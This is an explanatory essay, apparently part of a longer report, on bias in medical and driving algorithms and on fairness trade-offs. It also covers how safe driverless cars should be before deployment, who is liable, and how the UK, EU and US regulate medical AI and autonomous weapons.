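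The program didn't use race, and it accurately predicted each patient's future health costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The program therefore gave them lower scores than their illnesses justified. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

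The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of getting help, the Black share of those selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that only compared predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was choosing cost as the target.

This made the program fairly easy to fix. The researchers worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a test on about 3.7 million patients, the new version cut the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The test used past records, so it didn't measure how many more Black patients later received help.

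### Too few examples of some people

A program can be trained to predict the right thing and still do badly on people who are rare in its training data. Haggenmüller and colleagues published their melanoma slides and photographs for others to use in developing AI. Only 16 of the 792 lesions came from patients recorded as having one of the three darkest skin types on the standard six-point scale, and those 16 included only two of the collection's 272 melanomas. A program tested on this collection could therefore miss both and lose less than one percentage point of overall sensitivity.

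Chest X-ray programs can fail in a similar way. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained programs on three large collections of X-rays and on a combined one. They counted how often each program labelled a sick patient as healthy, the most dangerous error in triage because the patient may go home. The programs consistently made this error more often with patients from groups that already get worse care, such as Black patients and women.

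Adding more examples may not be enough to fix this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports an audit of a newer kind of program that learns from both X-rays and text. Its rate of wrongly passing sick patients as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The audit's data contained similar numbers from the two groups (29,209 and 25,350). If the training data had the same balance, a shortage of examples can't be the main reason for the gap. The labels in these collections may also contribute, because they come from radiologists' reports, and a patient whose disease the radiologist overlooked is labeled healthy.

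Driverless cars have to detect pedestrians of every age and skin colour. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images. On average, their miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and it was significantly higher in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. Size may explain the gap, since a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. Children are also harder for human drivers to see, but that doesn't excuse the gap if the machine is supposed to be safer.

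Detection also appears to vary with skin colour, but the gap is smaller. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites an earlier finding that detectors miss pedestrians with darker skin more often. Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern (2019) put the difference in accuracy at about five percentage points and narrowed it by giving the under-represented group more weight in training.

The gap of 20 percentage points is in how often the detectors miss children in single images, so it doesn't show how much more likely a robotaxi is to hit a child. A moving car gets many images of the same person, and missing her in one of them may not matter. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which measure distance and don't need a clear photograph. The researchers tested published detectors because outsiders can't run the ones that companies install in their cars, so nobody outside those companies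 can say whether the same gap exists on the road.

### Measurements that are wrong for some people

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through the skin. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of the light. Manufacturers calibrate the devices against blood samples from volunteers, and if few of those volunteers have dark skin, the readings will be less accurate for people who do.

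Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time from patients at the University of Michigan. Most doctors would find an oximeter reading of 92% to 96% reassuring. When the oximeter gave a reading in that range, the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, in 11.7% of cases among Black patients, about three times the 3.6% among white patients. In a larger dataset from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

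Any program that uses these readings will inherit the error, however carefully its developers choose the target and the training data. A program that warns nurses when oxygen drops below 90% would apply the same rule to every patient, but its warnings would more often come too late for Black patients. An ordinary audit could miss this because the hospital's records contain the same false readings. Sjoding and colleagues found the problem only because they had blood samples to check the readings against.

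Doctors had evidence of the problem long before that. Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported in 1990 that oximeters were less accurate in Black patients on ventilators. The US Food and Drug Administration's older guidance asked manufacturers to test a device on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025, the agency proposed tests on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. That should improve new oximeters, but hospitals already own many old ones.

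### A choice of values inside a formula

People can disagree about what a program should try to achieve even when its data and predictions are sound. Britain has more people waiting for a liver than it has donors. Until 2018, it offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the national scheme that replaced this. One statistical model predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant. For most patients, the Transplant Benefit Score combines the two to estimate how much life a new liver would add.

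The score counts only the next five years. This limit can determine which patient comes first, as this invented example shows.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Expected survival with one, counting five years at most | 4.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Benefit on the five-year count | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Expected survival with one, counting every year | 30 years | 13 years |
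| Benefit when every year counts | 28 years | 11.6 years |

The older patient ranks first when only five years are counted, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years over a lifetime. Nearly everyone who gets a transplant is likely to survive most of the five years, so the score depends heavily on who would die soonest without one, which is often the older patient.

After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger patients to older ones, but death rates also evened out between age groups, and fewer patients died in their first months on the waiting list. The five-year limit also has a practical defence, since doctors can predict survival over five years much better than over thirty. Even with more accurate predictions, people could reasonably prefer the new scheme because they think the person closest to death should come first, or object to it because they think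 a 30-year-old has more to lose.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues argue in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) that patients and doctors need a transparent algorithm to understand the basis for its decisions. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to its *nlos 66 month monitoring report*. New estimates can correct a bad prediction, but someone still has to decide how many years of life the score should count.

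### Language models and a patient's stated identity

Language models have no single formula to examine, so auditors change one detail of a case and compare the answers, as the MedGuard researchers did with race. Mahmud Omar and colleagues used this method in a *Nature Medicine* study published in April 2025, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that they wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, with the same medical facts but different social descriptions. Nine language models produced over 1.7 million answers, or about six per version from each model.

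All nine models changed their advice depending on how the patient was described. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients.

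It is harder to say which patients would be worse off. An unnecessary invasive procedure is harmful, but sending someone to urgent care could save a life if the danger was underestimated in the other versions of the case. Some descriptions are also medically relevant. A doctor might sensibly keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because he has nowhere to recover, but it is much harder to medically justify ordering a scan because a patient is rich.

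Other audits have found different biases in different models, so results for one model may not hold for another. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier studies, reports that changing a model's instructions and using algorithms designed to reduce bias both "showed promise". But the MedGuard researchers found only small and inconsistent gains from telling models to behave safely, so hospitals should test any such fix on their own model. Omar's team plans to simulate longer conversations and try models in hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. That would show whether the bias persists when a doctor can question the advice.

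### Why an alert can't be fair in every way

Even with perfect data and no prejudice, a program usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Suppose a hospital uses a program to warn staff of a medical emergency in two groups of 1,000 patients each. The emergency affects 20% of group A and 40% of group B. In both groups, the program catches 70% of real cases, and 60% of its alerts are right.

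| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 400 |
| Real cases caught | 140 | 280 |
| False alarms | 93 | 187 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 600 |
| Share of unaffected patients who get a false alarm | 11.7% | 31.1% |

An alert is equally likely to be right in both groups, so a nurse would see no difference between them. But a healthy patient in group B is nearly three times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group A.

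This follows from arithmetic, whatever the program is made of. Let p be the share of patients who have the condition, s the sensitivity, and v the share of alerts that are right. For each patient in a group, there are ps correct alerts on average. If a share v of all alerts is right, there are (1 − v)/v false alerts for every correct one, which makes ps(1 − v)/v false alerts. These all go to the unaffected patients, who make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives the false-alarm rate:

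false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Chouldechova (2017) sets out this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writing one minus the miss rate where s is used here. For group A, it gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 11.7%. For group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.667 instead of 0.25, and the result is 31.1%. If v and s are the same in both groups but p isn't, the false-alarm rates have to differ. The only exceptions are useless or impossible in practice, such as a program that catches nobody or one whose alerts are never wrong.

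The hospital therefore has to choose which measure to let differ between the groups. It could lower group B's false-alarm rate to 11.7% and keep 60% of alerts correct, but the program would then catch only 26% of the group's real cases. It would miss 295 people instead of 120, which few hospitals would accept for an emergency.

Alternatively, the program could catch 70% of cases and have an 11.7% false-alarm rate in both groups. This would happen if it were equally good at separating sick patients from healthy ones in each group and used the same cut-off. But 80% of group B's alerts would be right, compared with 60% of group A's, so staff might start to take group A's alerts less seriously. For an emergency alert, this still looks like the better choice, because it doesn't leave a larger share of one group's sick patients without a warning. The hospital might decide differently if the treatment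 were dangerous and the condition mild.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had shown that among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The maker of COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both races. Both claims were true. In the Florida data that both sides used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so ratings that were equally reliable for both races had to produce unequal error rates.

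The same arithmetic may explain part of the gap in the chest X-ray audits. Lung disease is much rarer in young women than in women over 80, so a program with a single cut-off may be unable to perform equally well for both groups on every measure. A gap in error rates therefore isn't proof of bad training data, though a missed diagnosis is just as harmful whatever the cause.

Differences in prevalence (p) may be misleading. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data record only detected offences, and police solved fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, that group will appear to reoffend more. In medicine, if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, it will look rarer in that group, and a program whose predictions match their records will look fairer than it is.

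### Whether algorithms are easier to correct than people

Supporters of algorithms can accept all of this and still prefer them, because people are biased too and are much harder to examine. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the health-cost audit with Obermeyer, made this argument in the *New York Times* in 2019. He compared that audit with an earlier study in which he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers about 5,000 invented job applications. Applications with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies than similar ones with Black-sounding names. The study took months of undercover work and couldn't show why any particular employer had discriminated. In the health-cost audit, the researchers could find the cause of the bias in existing records and test a fix by changing the formula.

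The language-model audit also used a test that wouldn't work on doctors, who would notice if they were shown the same patient 32 times with a different identity each time. A model can answer each version without remembering the others, and developers can repeat the whole test after every update. Correcting one program can also improve decisions everywhere it runs, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one at a time and can't be sure the training worked.

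An algorithm can reveal unfairness in human judgement. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) studied why Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose knees look equally damaged on an X-ray. The usual scale for grading the damage came from studies of white British patients decades ago, and it might overlook some of the damage that causes pain. Doctors who rely on it might then conclude that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

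Pierson's team trained a program to predict from knee X-rays how much pain each patient reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. In patients the program hadn't seen, its predictions explained 43% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while radiologists' grades of the same X-rays explained only 9%. So the X-rays showed signs of painful damage that the standard grades didn't capture. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents this as a new use of machine learning, because the team built the program specifically to remedy a health disparity.

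The program therefore reduced the share of the pain gap that X-rays left unexplained, but the study didn't test whether anyone had less pain as a result. If surgeons used the program's scores, more Black patients might qualify for knee replacements, but that would need to be tested in a trial. As with the health-cost program, the result depended on what the program was trained to predict. Pierson's program learned from the pain that patients reported rather than from records that reflected unequal care.

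The argument that algorithms are easier to correct holds only if auditors can examine both the system and what happened to the people it assessed. Obermeyer's team had the program's scores and the patients' medical records. The scores could show that Black patients got less help, but the team needed the records to see that these patients were sicker. Without the scores, it wouldn't have known that a program was responsible.

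Outsiders often lack access to a program, its outcomes, or both. Anyone can question a public language model, but the company sees far more of what its users do next. Hospitals see what happens to their patients, but a supplier may keep the program's workings secret, as Epic did with its sepsis model. Outsiders can neither examine the targeting program that Israeli officers described nor see its outcomes, so they can't tell whether its mistakes fell more heavily on some groups than others.

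## What level of safety to require before a machine decides alone

Deciding whether a machine should act without a person requires knowing its error rate and choosing what rate is low enough. That limit can be absolute, meaning a fixed level of risk the machine must not exceed, or relative, meaning the machine only has to compare well with something else. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) warns that rules written with absolute safety in mind could keep driverless cars off the road altogether, because nobody can remove every risk from a car that moves among other people.

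### Four possible standards

The usual proposal is that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as human drivers, a standard engineers call "positive risk balance". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that a regulator could set a stricter test by comparing the cars only with unimpaired drivers.

Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of a city's miles and have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while dangerous drivers cover the other 10% and have 22. A driverless car with 3 would meet a standard set at the average of 4 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22), but not one set at the careful drivers' rate.

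| Standard | Highest rate allowed | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4 | Passes |
| Careful and competent driver | 2 | Fails |
| Best available alternative, here a bus assumed to be ten times as safe as the average driver | 0.4 | Fails |
| Absolute limit, here set at 0.01 | 0.01 | Fails |

If the car replaced a random sample of the city's driving, it would prevent a quarter of the injury crashes on those miles. If it replaced only careful taxi drivers, injury crashes on those miles would rise by 50%. The car meets the first standard, but it reduces crashes only if dangerous drivers would have driven more than 5% of the miles it replaces.

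Comparing a machine with the best available alternative can also justify a lower safety requirement. In the trial of diabetic eye screening, everyone offered an AI examination during a clinic visit had it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor went. Suppose the program detects 87% of cases and a specialist would detect 95%. Out of 100 patients with the disease, the program would find 87, while referring them to a specialist would find about 21. Requiring the program to match a specialist would rule it out and leave most of these patients undiagnosed. In a hospital where every patient already sees a specialist, the same program would be the worse choice.

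Aviation's absolute target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would be extremely strict for cars. In a billion hours at 25 miles per hour, cars cover 25 billion miles, and about 275 people die over that distance at the current American rate. The comparison is loose, since the aviation target applies to each critical system and one failure can kill hundreds of people. An absolute limit usefully doesn't get easier to meet when human drivers are bad. But it could exclude a car that would save thousands of lives, and no practical amount of test driving could prove that a car met it.

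### The argument against waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many people would die if regulators waited for a nearly perfect driverless car. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user has to make assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe they are at first and later, whether older ones can be upgraded, how much people travel, and how much safer ordinary cars become, because the model doesn't predict any of these.

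In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They found that waiting didn't save lives in the long run under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Allowing the cars earlier also saved more lives in the short run under nearly all conditions.

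RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven in the US after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but save 580,000 lives by 2070.

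RAND emphasises that cars improve faster when they drive more. That can't explain most of the gap between these two scenarios, because the early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones go on sale. A much simpler calculation helps to show what does:

lives saved per year = deaths without driverless cars × driverless share of miles × reduction in death rate

If we assume that 50,000 people a year would die in crashes without driverless cars, that adoption and safety both rise in a straight line, and that every car gets the latest software, the results are close to RAND's. We can then easily change one assumption at a time.

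| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| On sale in 2020, 90% safer by 2035 | 1,050,000 |
| On sale in 2020, 90% safer by 2040 | 1,030,000 |
| On sale in 2020, never more than 10% safer | 120,000 |
| On sale in 2040, already 90% safer | 540,000 |

The head start in adoption matters a great deal if, and only if, the cars eventually improve, while learning five years more slowly makes little difference. With these numbers, deploying early is better than waiting if the early cars, averaged over all their miles, are more than 45% safer than human drivers.

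Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars would improve rapidly without widespread deployment. Waymo's record is some evidence against this. Its cars were crashing far less often than people within about 50 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. A lower crash rate doesn't prove a lower death rate, and Waymo still needed public roads to improve its cars. But it seems to have learned much of what it needed from a limited release, without selling millions of cars that drove barely better than people.

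Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that a standard of "just better" than average may be too permissive, given what people expect of machines, and that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra had earlier raised the possibility that allowing cars that drive slightly worse than people could save lives overall if the cars then improved faster. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, when RAND published the 2017 report. RAND says he had no influence on it.

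### Objections to early deployment

The cars might not improve as RAND's early scenario assumes. A company that can already sell a car that is 10% safer has less reason to spend money on making it 90% safer, unless competitors or regulators force it to. A regulator could reduce this risk by issuing permits that expire and requiring the cars to meet a stricter standard at each renewal.

Early accidents could also turn the public against the cars. Kalra told RAND that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", potentially causing the greatest loss of life of all. In the simplified calculation, if early release had a 50% chance of ending driverless cars for good, it would save 525,000 lives on average, slightly fewer than waiting. A temporary restriction, such as California's freeway ban, would do far less harm. The probability of a permanent ban is hard to estimate, but the possibility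 is a good reason to keep early fleets small and investigate their failures openly.

Automation may also harm different people from those it saves. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. Hardly anyone would call this a success, despite 30,000 fewer deaths. In a milder version, robotaxi passengers face no risk, while the risk to pedestrians triples. The benefit goes to someone else, and pedestrians can't avoid the added risk by refusing to ride.

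Carmakers could have a commercial reason to shift risk from passengers to people outside the car, since passengers are their customers. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) notes that programmers may give priority to the people inside. Waymo's own figures show little sign of this so far. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites them as showing 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have.

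Koopman would replace the single average with several requirements, all of which a car must meet. It should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, and not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group. It should also follow traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, and have no unresolved defect that would lead to a recall. A car could then fail for faults such as passing stopped school buses, which barely affect a crash rate.

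A car can fail one of Koopman's requirements and easily pass the others, so the requirements work better if a regulator can respond to each failure with a restriction that fits it. Taking every Waymo car off the road over the school-bus fault would have put human drivers, who crash more often, back on the same streets. Keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day would have dealt with the danger while returning far fewer trips to human drivers.

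Safer cars could also fail to reduce deaths if people travel more. If deaths per mile fell by 20% but cheap rides increased the miles driven by 25%, just as many people would die (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). This is why Koopman prefers to count deaths per head of population.

### Progress, perfection and the average driver

Road-safety advocates reacted in opposite ways in July 2026 to the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he said that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard", as it was for seat belts and airbags. He wants people to judge the cars on data from millions of miles and not overreact to a single viral video.

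Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts the finding but calls the human driver an "unlivable standard". It points out that the study counted only collisions, not cars that block ambulances or park in bike lanes. It also argues that cities should invest in public transport, which is much safer than any kind of car. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, had already complained that claims about lives saved by self-driving cars distract from other ways to make traffic safer.

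Adkins is right that it would be a mistake to ban a car for having any crashes when the alternative is a worse driver. But a standard between progress and perfection is possible, such as the safety of a careful human driver. A viral video can also be good evidence of a software fault that the whole fleet shares. Streetsblog's argument is mainly about what cities should build. A city can both license robotaxis and run more buses, so the two positions conflict only if the taxis take passengers, road space or money from the buses.

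### Who answers for a death

It is harder to know whom to blame when a driverless car kills someone than when a drunk driver does, because the passenger wasn't driving and the engineers may not have known how the car would react. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". He argued that the makers of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it does, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible, and nobody else is in a better position to answer for it.

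An engineer can be responsible for releasing a badly tested program without foreseeing the exact accident, which narrows the gap in responsibility. For example, people can hold Uber responsible for its decisions about braking and staffing before the Tempe crash. A gap remains when a company has done everything it reasonably could and the car still kills someone. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but the victim's family can still be owed compensation.

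People may also blame the wrong person when a system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The blame had some basis, since she had been looking away from the road, but it didn't extend to the people who had designed a job that few could do well.

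Product liability is one of several ways the law divides the cost of an accident. A manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, often even if it wasn't careless. The victim still has to show a defect, which is difficult when the evidence is in the company's software and logs. A new EU directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software is a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, lets them presume that the product was defective.

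Operators have duties of their own. A taxi company has to maintain its cars and keep them within their operating conditions, and a hospital has to train the staff who use a program. A doctor who follows a program's wrong advice can still be liable if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the mistake.

Insurance can pay the victim before anyone has established who was at fault. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the injured person, who doesn't have to work out whether a sensor or a software update failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

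A good safety record shouldn't protect a company from liability for a particular crash. A person who has driven safely for 30 years is still liable if she runs a red light and hits someone. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists negligence among the reasons that being better than a human driver on average isn't enough.

### Rules for driverless cars

Britain has chosen to measure self-driving cars against careful drivers rather than average ones. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. The draft principles in *Automated vehicles* set the minimum at "equivalent to" such drivers. The government decided against a higher standard because nobody could define one, and because it might delay cars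 that would save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

The draft has no numerical target. The government's reasons are that small pilots won't produce enough data, some areas' police records are unreliable, and crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car in the first place. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and responding to instructions from emergency services. One is that cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Another is that comparisons with people should use sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers.

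The government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. Judging safety by a driving test is reasonable for people, because someone who handles a busy junction well can almost certainly also recognise a closed lane. A learned program might handle the junction perfectly and still drive into the closed lane. Behavioural tests are therefore useful for finding known faults, but the annual monitoring that the Act requires will have to find the others.

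The Act also changes who is responsible. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the Act creates "authorised self-driving entities" and defines a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. While the car drives itself, this person can't normally be prosecuted for how it drives, and the authorised entity has to answer to the regulator. Withholding safety information, as Cruise did in California, can be a crime under the Act.

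Most of this isn't in operation yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. A draft United Nations regulation uses a similar standard and could take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

American federal regulators rely heavily on recalls, which require an identifiable defect. Koopman points out that recalls would miss a fleet that drove only as well as the average 18-year-old. Its cars might have no specific fault to repair, but filling a city with them could make it more dangerous than it is now.

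### Rules for medical AI

The EU's AI Act classifies software that sorts emergency patients as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness isn't enough, since doctors trained to evaluate AI critically still scored worse when its advice contained errors. A hospital could meet the wording of the law with a training course and a stop button, even if its staff still missed most of the program's mistakes.

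The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as a device. A company usually gets clearance by showing that its program is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so it may never have to compare the program with a doctor. The FDA reviews new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device by a separate route, which it used for the diabetic eye program IDx-DR in 2018. It can also approve planned updates in advance, so that the company doesn't need a new review for each one.

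Some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctor can independently check the basis for its advice. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for this exemption. Requiring less of a program that only advises is sensible, but the exemption relies on doctors actually checking, and experiments on automation bias show that they often don't.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

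The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to follow the law of war. It doesn't ban these weapons or set a maximum error rate.

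The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A program that only recommends targets is therefore not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each attack, even if he spends just 20 seconds on it. CSIS wants the definition to include software that directs other weapons, because the decision to strike may be made in that software rather than in the drone it directs.

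On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable. Commanders must therefore answer for a mistaken attack, but they may still have too little information to prevent one, as the Patriot crews did.

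Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. The bill it describes would require that operators be able to supervise and stop each system. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a mistaken strike, investigators would need those records to tell whether the officer or the software made the error.
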